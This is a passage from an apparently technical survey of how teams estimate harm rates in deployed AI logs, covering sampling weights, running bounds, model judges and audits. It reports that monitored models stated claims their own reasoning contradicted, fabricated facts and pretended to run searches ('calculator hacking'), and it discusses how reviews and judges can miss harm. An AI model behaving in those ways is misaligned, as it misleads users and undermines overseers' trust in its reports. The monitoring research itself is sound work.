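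It's easy to violate this by accident. Suppose users report 45 of the 90 harmful unflagged conversations, and reviewers enter them as if the 1% draw had selected them. Each then counts as 100 conversations, which adds 4,500 to the estimated number of harmful conversations and raises the estimated harm rate to about 5.3%. The team should instead treat reported conversations as a separate group, read all of them and give them an inclusion probability of 1, so that each counts once.

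The recorded probability also has to match the actual chance that a conversation is reviewed. If reviewers never get to half of the selected flagged conversations, that chance is 5%, not the planned 10%. Weighting by 10% then gives an estimate of about 0.5% for a log with a harm rate of 0.89%. Weighting by 5% is safe only if reviewers skip conversations because of their workload and not because of the content. A better solution is to keep every selected conversation in the calculation and count those without a label as harmful, as with unreadable files in a shuffled review.

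### Separate bounds for each stratum

The team can also treat the flagged and unflagged conversations as two strata, each with its own running bound, instead of using a single weighted bound. Reviewers shuffle the conversations within each stratum, and the team multiplies each upper bound by its stratum's share of the log and adds the results. Both bounds have to hold at once, so each gets an error allowance of 2.5%.

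With 80 harms in 1,000 flagged reviews and one in 900 unflagged reviews, well-chosen stakes give upper bounds of about 10.5% and 0.73%. For the whole log this gives

$$0.1\times10.5\%+0.9\times0.73\%\approx1.7\%,$$

compared with 1.4% for the single weighted bound. As with the daily bounds for a log read in time order, the sum allows for both rates being near their upper limits at the same time.

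Hait considers a simple case with $J$ equal strata and finds that computing a separate bound for each makes the combined interval at least $\sqrt{J}$ times as wide as a single one. With four strata, it is at least twice as wide, and a comparable decision takes about four times as many reviews. But Hait notes that Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024) built sharper tests, which combine the evidence from the strata before drawing a conclusion.

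Separate bounds are worth the extra reviews if the team will use them individually. For instance, a bound on the unflagged stratum shows how much harm the classifier misses. The team can also recalculate the overall bound for a different mix of flagged and unflagged conversations without more reviews. If 15% of conversations were flagged instead of 10%, the overall bound would be about 2.2%, provided the rates within each stratum stayed the same.

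### Records with no chance of review

Weighting can't help with a record whose inclusion probability is zero. If a share ρ of the traffic has no chance of review, and $U$ is the upper bound on the harm rate for the rest, the bound for all traffic is

$$(1-\rho)\,U+\rho .$$

If 5% of traffic is unlogged and the upper bound on the harm rate in the rest is 1%, the upper bound for all traffic is (0.95 × 1%) + 5% = 5.95%. This assumes that every unlogged conversation was harmful, which is unlikely, but the log contains no evidence against it.

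The team therefore cannot show that the harm rate is below a tolerance of 1% if 1% or more of the traffic is missing, however much it reads. If 0.5% is missing, the team has to show that the rate in the rest is below about 0.503%. At half stakes, this takes about 1,190 reviews that find no harm, twice as many as with a complete log.

A team that reads only flagged conversations has a much larger gap. In the example, even if it read all 10,000 of them and found all 800 harms among them, the log's harm rate could still be anywhere from 0.8% to 90.8%. Shekhar and colleagues call limits like these "logical" because they follow from counting alone and hold with certainty. The usual remedy is to give unflagged conversations some chance of review, even a small one.

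Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, apply the same worst-case reasoning to the success rates of AI agents. In one example, the calibration data provide no useful information about 20% of the cases, and the other 80% contribute 44.5 percentage points to the overall success rate. The overall rate must therefore be between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%, but extrapolating from the short agent runs gave 43.1%, which is below the worst-case range.

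Outside evidence can narrow the range. If the team can show that unlogged traffic has a harm rate of at most 4%, the upper bound in the first example falls from 5.95% to 1.15%. Arguing that unlogged traffic resembles logged traffic is weak support for such a limit, because the reason a product keeps no log may also affect who uses it and for what purpose.

The team also has to know how many conversations are missing from the log. The operator can count every conversation it serves, including those it doesn't store, and compare this count with the size of the log. Without such a count, the team can't put a limit on ρ and so has no useful bound on delivered harm.

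### A threshold that changes during the review

Operators adjust their classifiers, sometimes because of what reviewers have just found. The weighted bound remains valid after these changes as long as each conversation keeps the inclusion probability that applied when the team decided whether to select it. Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove that their bounds hold for selection rules that change over time and depend on earlier results.

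Suppose that halfway through the example, the operator raises the classifier's threshold, so 2,000 later conversations that it would have flagged before, 100 of them harmful, go unflagged. The team now selects each of these with a 1% chance and finds about one of the harmful ones, which correctly counts as 100. If an analyst later applies the old threshold to the whole log, that conversation counts as only 10, and the estimate falls from 0.89% to about 0.80%. The team should store the selection probability with each record at the time of selection and never recalculate it from the current settings.

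Rescanning old records changes their probability of inclusion. If a conversation first had a 1% chance of selection, and a new classifier later gives it a separate 10% chance, its total inclusion probability is $1-0.99\times0.9=10.9\%$. Keeping the original weight of 100 would count it about eleven times too heavily. If later labels determine which records are rescanned, this calculation no longer gives the right probability. It's easier to rescan only the conversations that the team has not yet considered.

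The probabilities also have to stay above a minimum set in advance, because λ depends on that minimum. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at Pinterest, where risk scores influence the daily sample but a floor keeps unscored items in it.

Reviews may also lead to bans, which change later traffic. The weighted bound still covers the harm rate of the traffic that occurred, because the random selection works the same way whatever produced the next conversation. But that rate depends partly on the team's earlier reviews. Waudby-Smith and colleagues similarly note that, with such feedback, the result of their own method no longer describes what would have happened under a different selection rule.

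### Reviewers who choose the next case

An experienced reviewer who finds a harmful conversation will want to look for similar ones. This is a good way to find harm, but hand-picked cases have no known inclusion probability, so their average doesn't estimate the log's harm rate.

A team can let reviewers follow leads and still get a valid bound if it keeps some random selection. Suppose the reviewer names a conversation before each review. There is an 80% chance that the reviewer reads that conversation next, and a 20% chance that the reviewer reads one drawn at random from the whole unread log. Every unread conversation then has a known chance of coming next, and the method of Shekhar and colleagues applies. The method in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) likewise keeps its running guarantee by holding every labelling probability above a minimum.

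The largest weight is about five, so at full stakes, meeting a 1% tolerance takes about 1,500 reviews with no harm found, about 300 of them random. The chosen cases barely tighten the bound, so the team might as well calculate the harm rate from the random fifth alone and use the other reviews to look for problems.

### What a freely directed audit can show

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask what a team can infer when an auditor decides where to look as the audit proceeds. They agree that such an audit can't estimate average performance, but it can test the claim that the system meets a standard in every subgroup above a certain size. Rejecting this claim means at least one such subgroup fails the standard.

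In the running example, the claim might be that the harm rate is at most 2% in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the log. Before each review, the auditor picks a subgroup based on everything found so far and draws a random conversation from it. In a simple version of the test, the auditor bets on a harm rate of 8%. Each harmful conversation multiplies the auditor's capital by 0.08/0.02 = 4, and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.92/0.98, or about 0.94. If the claim is true, the capital can't grow on average whichever subgroups the auditor picks, so the usual threshold of 20 still applies.

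An auditor who starts with the flagged conversations, where the harm rate is 8%, will typically reject the claim after about 57 reviews. This result is useful, but the team can't tell from it whether the log's overall harm rate is 0.89% or 5%.

The test also misses harm that is spread too thinly. Even if the auditor could put all 90 harmful unflagged conversations into one subgroup of 5,000, that subgroup's harm rate would be only 1.8%, which meets the standard. The auditor may choose any subgroup but not the conversation within it, so the theorem does not cover someone who searches for a keyword and opens the worst-looking result.

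A passing result is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues test a second claim, that the auditor's strategy will reach failing subgroups within a fixed budget of cases and then keep selecting them. They prove that no valid test at the 5% level can have more than a 5% chance of rejecting this claim before the budget runs out, so the test can start only once the auditor reaches the budget. In the example, with a bet on a harm rate of 0.5%, the test then needs at least 198 harmless conversations to pass the system.

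A pass shows only that this strategy did not keep finding failing subgroups. The result extends to the whole system, in the limit of a large budget, if the strategy is certain to find a failing subgroup eventually whenever one exists. That is a strong assumption about a human reviewer with a few dozen cases. The team can run both tests at 5% without dividing the error allowance between them, because the two claims can't both be true.

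In simulations based on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Zhou and colleagues made a system perform worse on chemistry, especially at higher education levels. An auditor that already knew where the failures were needed about 15 to 25 cases to detect them. Audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed the system. Zhou and colleagues warn that these passing results could look like evidence of robustness.

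They also audited a language model that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category of fact. The standard required 83% agreement in every subgroup that made up at least 5% of cases, so the model failed despite its higher average. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and usually needed fewer cases than the fixed plans to show the failure.

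Both experiments used automated auditors, so they don't show how well human reviewers would do. An auditor's skill affects the chance of finding a failing subgroup but not the error guarantee.

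## Simulated audits with repeated looks and model judges

Nobody knows the true harm rate of a real log, so a team can't check whether its bound contained that rate. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true rate and can count how often a bound misses it. The researcher can also measure how much error a model judge adds and how well human labels correct that error.

### Coverage over thousands of looks

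Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of agent episodes and recomputed two intervals for the agent's success rate after each episode, for up to 3,000 episodes. An ordinary interval, built from the estimate and its standard error, contained the true rate at every look in 53.5% of the streams. The running bound did so in 99.5%. With only 200 streams, these percentages are uncertain, with 95% ranges of about 47% to 60% and 97% to 99.9%.

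Gao and colleagues simulated 500 streams of 10,000 items, with a budget of about 2,000 human labels per stream. At the last look, their running bound was 5.4 percentage points wide on average, compared with 3.4 points for the fixed-sample interval they computed once at the end. Width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so the running bound would need about two and a half times as many labels to be equally narrow.

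### Tasks from the same repository

Ameur and colleagues ran a separate simulation to study clustering, in which eight equally good coding systems attempted ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Any claim that one system was better than another was therefore false.

Treating the 400 tasks as independent produced at least one false claim in 18.8% of runs. Treating each repository as one unit reduced this to 3.5%. Both analyses corrected for comparing 28 pairs of systems, so the difference comes from grouping tasks by repository. The uncertainty ranges around these figures suggest there were about 400 runs.

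This simulation involved only one look at the results. The running bound in the first simulation assumes independently drawn tasks, and Ameur and colleagues say its guarantee does not hold for clustered ones. A team that looks repeatedly at clustered data has to account for both the repeated looks and the clustering, for example by making one bet per user.

### A judge's flag rate is not the harm rate

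A model judge is cheap enough to run on a whole log, in which case its flag rate, the share of conversations it marks as harmful, has no sampling error. If the team runs the judge on a random sample instead, a running bound on the judge's labels covers the flag rate for the whole log. In both cases, the flag rate can differ from the harm rate because the judge can mislabel conversations.

The difference depends on two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity $t$ is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged. If the harm rate is θ, the flag rate is

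$$p=\theta s+(1-\theta)(1-t).$$

Suppose 1.5% of conversations are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 0.7% of the log, so a team that treats flags as harm would wrongly announce that the rate is below 1%. If instead the harm rate is 0.5% and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, it flags 1.4%, and the team would wrongly conclude that the rate is above 1%.

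If the team knows $s$ and $t$, it can solve the equation for the harm rate:

$$\theta=\frac{p+t-1}{s+t-1}.$$

In the second example this gives (1.395% − 1%) / 0.79 = 0.5%, which is correct. The formula comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978.

The team has to estimate $s$ and $t$ from conversations that people have labelled, and when harm is rare the estimated harm rate is very sensitive to $t$. If the true specificity in the second example is 99.2% and the team uses 99%, the estimated harm rate is 0.25%, half the true rate. Estimating a specificity near 99% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 hand-labelled harmless conversations. Without a judge, a half-stake review of the same log typically shows that the rate is below 1% after about 1,940 conversations.

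### Judges that miss more in long sessions

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the log as in the calibration sample, the hand-labelled conversations used to estimate $s$ and $t$. Write $s_0$ and $t_0$ for the rates in the calibration sample, and $s^*$ and $t^*$ for those in the log. Ameur and colleagues show that in large samples the corrected estimate is off by

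$$\frac{\theta\,(s^*-s_0)+(1-\theta)(t_0-t^*)}{s_0+t_0-1}.$$

Suppose a judge catches 85% of short harmful agent sessions but only 35% of long ones, with a specificity of 99% at both lengths. In the calibration sample, half the harmful sessions are long, so the measured sensitivity is 60%. In the log under review, 90% of the harmful sessions are long, so the judge catches only 40% of them overall. If the true harm rate is 1.2%, correcting with the 60% sensitivity gives an estimate of 0.79%.

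Reading more of the log with the same judge doesn't help, because the formula doesn't include the sample size. A running bound on the flag rate would narrow, and after the correction it would converge to 0.79%.

Real judges can vary this much. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent sessions with expert labels, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of sessions but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Correcting each agent's success rate with error rates measured on the other agents gave biases from +9.7 to −18.6 percentage points. The analysis doesn't show that length caused the drop, since long sessions probably differ in other ways.

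Ameur and colleagues compared four agents in a simulation of 250 runs. They gave the correction the exact average sensitivity and specificity of the calibration sessions, so the only remaining error came from applying those averages to different agents. The largest bias was 24.5 points. The 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time, and the method never ranked the four agents correctly.

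One remedy is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each type of session. When Ameur and colleagues supplied the exact rates for each type, the average error fell from 16.8 points to 1.8. A real team would have to estimate those rates. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues sorted sessions into 48 types by length, task family and amount of tool use, and required at least five calibration labels of each outcome per type. With 600 labels, the types with enough labels covered 21% of the sessions under review, and the corrected rate was off by 18.8 points on average. With 4,800 labels, they covered 80%, and the average error was still 7.7 points.

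This approach is impractical when harm is rare. Five harmful examples in each of 48 types makes 240 in total. At a harm rate of 0.5%, a team would have to read about 48,000 randomly chosen conversations to find that many, and more if the examples were spread unevenly across the types.

### Why more judges may not help

A team might instead ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If the calls are independent given the session, taking the majority of five raises sensitivity from 85% to 97% on short sessions but lowers it from 35% to about 24% on long ones, so the bias from a different mix of sessions can grow.

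Three different judges can in principle replace human labels, because the pattern of their agreements determines both their error rates and the true harm rate. This works only if their errors are independent given the true label and the type of session, which is unlikely for judges built on the same underlying model. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of this approach rose from 0.9 points to 3.4 as the judges' errors became more alike. When humans labeled a random 10% of sessions, the average error stayed below 1 point throughout.

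### Combining the judge with a random human audit

The method behind that last figure is augmented inverse-probability weighting. It starts from a prediction for every conversation and uses human labels on a random part to correct the predictions. Let $\hat y_i$ be the predicted chance that conversation $i$ is harmful, based on the judge's verdict and anything else known before the human review. With the inclusion probability $\pi_i$, the selection indicator $R_i$ and the human label $Y_i$ as in plain inverse-probability weighting, the estimate is

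$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat y_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-\hat y_i)\right].$$

$R_i/\pi_i$ averages 1 over the random selection, so the two predictions cancel and leave $Y_i$. The estimate is therefore correct on average even if the judge is useless, although a bad judge makes the estimate vary more. The cancellation fails if the prediction for a conversation uses that conversation's own human label.

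In the four-agent simulation, this estimator's largest bias was below 0.3 points, compared with 24.5 points for the correction that uses average error rates. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 93.9% of the time with a uniform audit and 95.0% when the audit favoured sessions with uncertain labels. In the simulation with 48 types of session, a uniform 12% audit gave an average error of about 2 points, however few calibration labels there were.

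The estimator also gives a running bound if the team bets on the quantity in square brackets instead of on the label and keeps its stakes below the smallest inclusion probability. This bound held in 199 of the 200 simulated streams.

A worked example shows how much a judge helps when harm is rare. Suppose a log of 100,000 conversations contains 500 harmful ones. The judge from the second example above flags 1,395 conversations, of which 400 are harmful, and misses the other 100 harmful ones. The predicted probability of harm is therefore 28.7% for flagged conversations and 0.1% for unflagged ones. The table gives the standard error of the estimated harm rate for three ways of using 2,000 human labels.

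| How the team spends 2,000 labels | Flagged read | Unflagged read | Weighted labels only | With the judge's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every conversation | 28 | 1,972 | 0.157 points | 0.137 points |
| Best split | 335 | 1,665 | 0.084 points | 0.082 points |
| Every flagged conversation | 1,395 | 605 | 0.127 points | 0.127 points |

The predictions help a little under a uniform audit and hardly at all otherwise. Most of the gain comes from using the flags to choose which conversations people read, though most of the conversations they read should still be unflagged.

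The best split depends on how uncertain the labels are in each group, which the team doesn't know at the start. Ameur and colleagues tested a plan that learns this from a first wave of random audits. Over 500 runs with 20,000 episodes, the plan's variance was 7.6% above the ideal, compared with 7.7% for a uniform audit. With 500,000 episodes, the plan came within 1.8% of the ideal. A uniform audit was already close to ideal in that simulation, so the plan could improve on it only slightly, and with 20,000 episodes the first wave offset nearly all of that improvement.

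### Labels saved by adaptive auditing

Gao and colleagues built a method that adjusts the audit continuously. Several cheap judges score each item as it arrives. The method uses earlier human labels to estimate how uncertain the human label is for such an item, then sends the item to a person with a probability proportional to that uncertainty, but never below a fixed minimum. It also learns from past labels how best to combine the judges' scores with the human labels.

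The table gives the average number of human labels needed for a running bound 10 percentage points wide. The alternative in each row is the best of the competing methods, all of which also used model predictions.

| Data | True average | Gao and colleagues | Best alternative | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated items | 0.50 | 620 | 734 | 16% |
| Agreement between a model judge and human preferences | 0.62 | about 870 | about 1,100 | 21% |
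| Political leaning of news articles | 0.52 | 483 | 566 | 15% |
| Share of headlines containing misinformation | 0.55 | 616 | 742 | 17% |

All the methods kept their coverage above 95%. The reduction in labels tended to grow as the target width shrank. For the news articles, reaching a width of 6 points took 1,032 labels instead of 1,342.

Gao and colleagues also tested worse simulated judges. In one test, all three judges had the same upward bias. In another, the correlation of their errors was raised from about 0.16 to 0.82, and in a third, all three got the same 8% of items wrong. Coverage held each time, as the theory predicts, because the guarantee depends on the random audit and not on the judges.

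In the simulated data, choosing items by their estimated uncertainty saved only about 10% of the labels that a uniform audit needed. Sending people the items on which the judges disagreed was markedly worse than choosing items at random. How the method used the judges' scores made a larger difference. With a uniform audit, it needed 36% fewer labels than a standard way of combining predictions with human labels, though part of that saving came from better betting.

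This is the reverse of the rare-harm example, where choosing what to read accounted for most of the improvement. The difference is probably because all four averages here are between 0.50 and 0.62, so a judge's score removes a lot of uncertainty from a typical item. A bound 10 points wide would also be far too wide for a tolerance of 1%. The savings in the table are therefore weak evidence of what a team would save on a harm review.

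### Choosing questions from a fixed benchmark

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar simulated a new model answering a list of 500 questions, using earlier models' results to predict which ones it would get right. They stopped once the running bound on the new model's accuracy was as narrow as their target, which ranged from 5 to 15 points.

The simulations compared uniform sampling with a rule that picks questions to make the capital grow as fast as possible against the current ends of the bound. They also included mixtures of rules. Each setting had 50 runs when the rule used the true chance of a correct answer to every question, and 16 when it used predictions.

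No rule was best in every case, and uniform sampling was often competitive. With betting bounds, the fast-growth rule did much worse than uniform sampling, even when it used the true chances. It gave some questions a very small chance of selection, which forced the stakes down, as happens with rarely sampled groups in a log. When the new model differed a lot from the earlier ones, the predictions were poor and the bounds narrowed more slowly.

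One setting resembles a harm review, because the model got only about 1.4% of the questions wrong. Uniform sampling worked well there too, but the narrowest target was 5 percentage points. Hsu and Shekhar also computed these bounds on a grid of 200 candidate rates, half a percentage point apart, which is too coarse for a tolerance of 1%. They warn that this shortcut is not valid in general.

The rules could also draw the same question twice, so a run could use all 500 draws without reaching its target, even though asking each question once would have given the exact accuracy. For a list this short, shuffling the questions and asking each one at most once is a better starting point.

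### Sixteen adversarial orderings

The simulations described so far draw their items at random. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, used deliberately unfavourable orders to test a running method that decides which of a model's answers to release. Their example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and citations.

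The model gives each answer a confidence score, and the method considers 15 cut-offs for that score. For each cut-off, it runs a separate bet against the claim that answers scoring at or above the cut-off fail too often. Each of those answers adds to the bet's capital if it passes the check and reduces the capital if it fails. Answers below the cut-off leave the capital unchanged. The method then releases answers using the lowest cut-off whose bet has built up enough capital. If no cut-off qualifies, it releases nothing.

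For the adversarial test, Khosravi and Huo sorted benchmark questions by confidence score and rearranged them in unfavourable ways. Twelve of the 16 settings used medical exam questions with three failure limits, and four used school mathematics. Each setting had ten streams. The failure rate among released answers stayed within the limit in all 160 streams, whereas releasing every answer exceeded the limit in all of them.

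However, the method released nothing in nine of the 16 settings, so at most 70 streams meaningfully tested the guarantee. Khosravi and Huo write in their abstract that it is the only method to avoid both violations and refusals in every setting, but these results contradict that. Refusing does not fully explain the method's good record, because an older method, conformal risk control, also released nothing in nine settings and still broke the limit in 36 streams. On eight benchmarks without the adversarial reordering, the new method had no violations in 480 streams and released between 29% and 72% of answers at the limits chosen for the main comparison.

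The method controls the share of released answers that fail the automatic check. This is closer to delivered harm than to attempted harm, and it leaves out any harm the check doesn't look for. The method also keeps this share down by withholding answers, which a team reviewing a log can't do because users have already received the replies. If harm rises on the last day of a log, even a good review can only detect the rise. The 160 streams therefore don't show that a bound on the harm rate stays valid when a log is read in a bad order.

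### Stable rates and correct human labels

Most of these simulations also keep the target fixed. Ameur and colleagues assume that the next episode has the same chance of success whatever came before, which rules out an update to the agent. Gao and colleagues drew their real-data streams at random from a fixed collection, which removed any trend over time. When a model changes halfway through a log, such a bound can contain only the running average of the changing rates, because there is no single underlying rate. High coverage in these simulations is not evidence of how the bound performs in that case.

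The simulated audits also treat the human label or the automatic check as the truth, so they can't detect reviewers' errors. Those errors carry over into the augmented estimate, and they could be larger than the width of the bound for harms on which even clinicians often disagree.

Reviewers can also reintroduce the judge's errors if they see its verdict before deciding. If they always agree with it, every human label matches the judge's, and the augmented estimate becomes an estimate of the flag rate (1.4% instead of 0.5% in the earlier example). The team should hide the verdict until the reviewer has recorded a label.

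## How harm rates are measured on deployed systems

Four measurements from 2026 show how researchers estimate harm rates on real logs. Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Dobi and colleagues measured how often people on Pinterest see posts that break its rules. The posts come from users rather than an AI system, but the sampling problem is the same. Another group looked for misconduct by coding agents in its own internal traffic and in *SWE-chat*, a collection of real sessions from open-source developers. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used public chatbot logs, mainly WildChat, to find out whether people leave a conversation after the model refuses a request. It doesn't measure a harm rate, but it is the only one of the four to report how much repeat users affect the standard errors.

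| Log | Unit | How items entered the sample | Who labelled them | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, August 2025 to March 2026 | Turn | Uniformly at random | GPT-5 Thinking | About 1.3 million conversations |
| Coding agents | Session | From two existing collections | Claude Opus 5, with a second model checking severe cases | 8,600 |
| Pinterest | View of a post | Daily random draw, weighted by views and risk score | A language model | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day per policy |
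| WildChat, riskier part | Conversation | Every conversation above a low risk score, up to a cap | GPT-5.4-mini, with a second model as fallback | Up to 36,410 per model |

### Cheap labels and very low rates

None of the four uses a running bound or stops early, and the low cost of labeling is probably the main reason. Kireyev puts the price of a model judge's labels at about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. A team can label a log of 100,000 conversations for about $30, so it saves very little by stopping after 600. Early stopping saves much more when people review the conversations.

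The ChatGPT rates are also far below 1%. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Under GPT-5.4, the rarest was reasoning in which the model mentions being evaluated, at 2.2 of every 100,000 turns, and the most common was stating something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates otherwise, at 322.3. At a tolerance of 1%, a half-stake review would typically pass every category within about 1,100 turns. That result would be nearly useless for unsafe assistance with self-harm, which occurred in 3.7 of every 100,000 turns, because the tolerance is 270 times that rate.

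A tolerance of 10 per 100,000 would be more informative, but showing that the self-harm rate meets it typically takes about 123,000 turns at half stakes. That is too many to read by hand, but a model judge could label them. Stopping after 123,000 turns would save about 577,000 of the 700,000 labels for GPT-5.4. At Kireyev's price, those saved labels would cost about $170, though GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort is probably much more expensive.

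At such low rates, the judge's errors can easily exceed sampling error. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless turns adds 10 false flags per 100,000, which is the whole tolerance. Dobi and colleagues therefore monitor false positives at least as closely as missed violations. They normally report the judge's rate uncorrected, but correct it once the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

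Clerical mistakes can matter even more. When Williams and colleagues registered their analysis plan, they entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of the correct 267.7. They later found and corrected the mistake, but no confidence interval would have revealed it.

### A ChatGPT measurement planned in advance

Before GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues decided to measure a two-week window starting seven days after release. They didn't look at the results until 21 April, well after the window had closed. Ordinary fixed-sample intervals are valid for a single planned look like this.

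The team also planned to show that no new type of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 turns. A type that common would produce about 20 examples in 700,000 turns, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than 10. Allowing for up to ten such types raises the total chance of error to 5%. The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic.

This calculation assumes that the automated audit detects any type that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that is thin, because the team knows of only one significant new type in the GPT-5 series. In that type, called calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found in retrospect that its audit would have caught it before release.

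Calculator hacking also shows how small sampling error is in a log of this size. Its rate under GPT-5.4 was 35.2 per 100,000 turns, or about 246 turns in a sample of 700,000. If turns are independent, the 95% interval is about 31 to 40 per 100,000, far above the team's forecast of 1.7. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast. Across all 20 categories, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that rates had not changed.

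### Rates that change over time

Williams and colleagues also compared rates from week to week. The median variation across categories was larger within one model's deployment than between adjacent models, though the largest changes came with new models. They warn that OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation) and made other adjustments while these models were deployed.

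Some of the weekly variation is probably chance. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week if they are spread evenly. At a rate of 5.6 per 100,000 turns, a typical week contains fewer than one case of unsafe self-harm assistance. Going from one case to two doubles the weekly rate but is little evidence about the model. Changes in common categories are more informative. GPT-5.2 fabricated facts in about 72 sampled turns a week, so a doubling there would be much larger than chance would explain.

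Harm rates can differ enough between models to mislead a review in time order. Hateful content rose from 11.4 per 100,000 turns under GPT-5 to 38.0 under GPT-5.1. Suppose a log contains 200,000 turns from GPT-5 followed by 200,000 from GPT-5.1, roughly the numbers that Williams and colleagues sampled. The overall rate is 24.7 per 100,000, which exceeds a tolerance of 20. If the rate was steady under each model, about 80% of half-stake reviews in time order would still give an all-clear at that tolerance before reaching the first GPT-5.1 turn. About half of all these reviews would do so within 100,000 turns. If the log were shuffled, at most 5% of reviews would give a false all-clear.

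WildChat provides cleaner evidence that a rate can drift without a new model. Its records include the exact model version and the settings that control the randomness of replies. The largest group that Kireyev analysed has 36,410 conversations, all answered by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The refusal rate in this group rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. After Kireyev adjusted for the content and riskiness of the prompts, adding the date changed the results very little. This suggests the refusal rate rose mainly because users were asking for different things.

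The refusal rate over the whole period was 16.3%. Suppose a team tolerates refusals in up to 12% of conversations and reads from the beginning, staking 30% of its capital on each conversation. If the November rate holds steady at first, the team will typically give an all-clear after about 440 conversations, even though the rate for the whole period is above its limit. A refusal is often the right response, so this isn't a false all-clear about harm. But a harm rate that depends on users' requests could drift in the same way.

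Pinterest accounts for changes over time by drawing a new sample of posts every day. Its system gives each post a weight $w$, which is the number of views multiplied by a risk score. It then draws a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 for each post, calculates $-\ln(U)/w$ and keeps the posts with the lowest results, up to the day's budget. Posts with many views or high risk scores are more likely to be selected, and the estimate corrects for this by dividing each post's contribution by its chance of selection.

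Using the risk score produced 6 to 11 times as many violating posts in the sample as weighting by views alone. In a simulation it also narrowed the intervals by about 46%. But raising the risk score to the fourth power made the intervals 2.9 times as wide as using it unchanged, because some posts then had a very small chance of selection.

Each of Pinterest's daily intervals covers only its own day, so a low harm rate on one day can't mask a high rate on the next. But Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, day-to-day changes come less from sampling error than from labelling decisions and shifts in topic. Reading more posts doesn't help with either, so they tell teams to improve the judge's instructions and have people check selected labels.

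Daily measurement still involves repeated looks at the data. Pinterest's system alerts staff when a weekly average moves by more than the smallest change it can reliably detect, which is about 2.8 standard errors. If daily errors are independent, the average will cross this threshold by chance on about two days a year for each policy. After an alert, staff relabel the same posts and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting that the change is real.

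### Repeat users

WildChat identifies users by a scrambled version of their internet address. Of the 36,410 conversations in the GPT-4 Turbo group, 92.9% come from addresses with more than one conversation in the group. The table shows how these repeated addresses affect the width, in percentage points, of Kireyev's 95% intervals for the effect of a refusal on whether the user sends another message.

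| Model | Conversations | Addresses | From repeat addresses | Width if conversations are independent | Width allowing for repeat addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14,966 | 10,399 | 34% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29,936 | 10,130 | 76% | 4.3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19,231 | 4,270 | 80% | 6.3 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 21,400 | 3,929 | 88% | 8.2 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 24,769 | 3,676 | 92% | 4.4 | 9.9 |
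| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 36,410 | 4,483 | 93% | 2.4 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20,690 | 1,017 | 96% | 0.8 | 1.0 |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, accounting for repeat addresses multiplies the standard error by 6.55, and so the variance by about 43. The 29,936 conversations therefore provide about as much information about the effect of refusals as 700 independent ones. If all the conversations were independent, refusals would appear to make users 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to send another message. After accounting for repeat addresses, the interval runs from −5.9 to 22.2 points, so the data don't show whether refusals raise or lower that chance.

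The share of conversations from repeat addresses poorly predicts how much the interval widens. GPT-4.1 mini has the highest share, with about 20 conversations per address, but its interval hardly widens. GPT-3.5 Turbo has only about three per address. The widening also depends on how similar each person's conversations are and whether a few people account for much of the log. Many GPT-3.5 Turbo users persisted after a refusal. Among follow-up messages that contained text, 78% repeated the refused request or tried harder to get around the refusal.

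These figures probably overstate the concentration in ordinary traffic, because Kireyev deliberately collected risky prompts for these groups. In the three WildChat samples of general traffic, repeat addresses account for 44%, 59% and 83% of conversations. Addresses also don't correspond exactly to people, since an office may share one and a person may use several.

A team can still ignore this clustering if it draws single conversations at random from a closed log, but not if it samples users and reads all of their conversations, or if it makes claims about future users.

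### One user and half the severe cases

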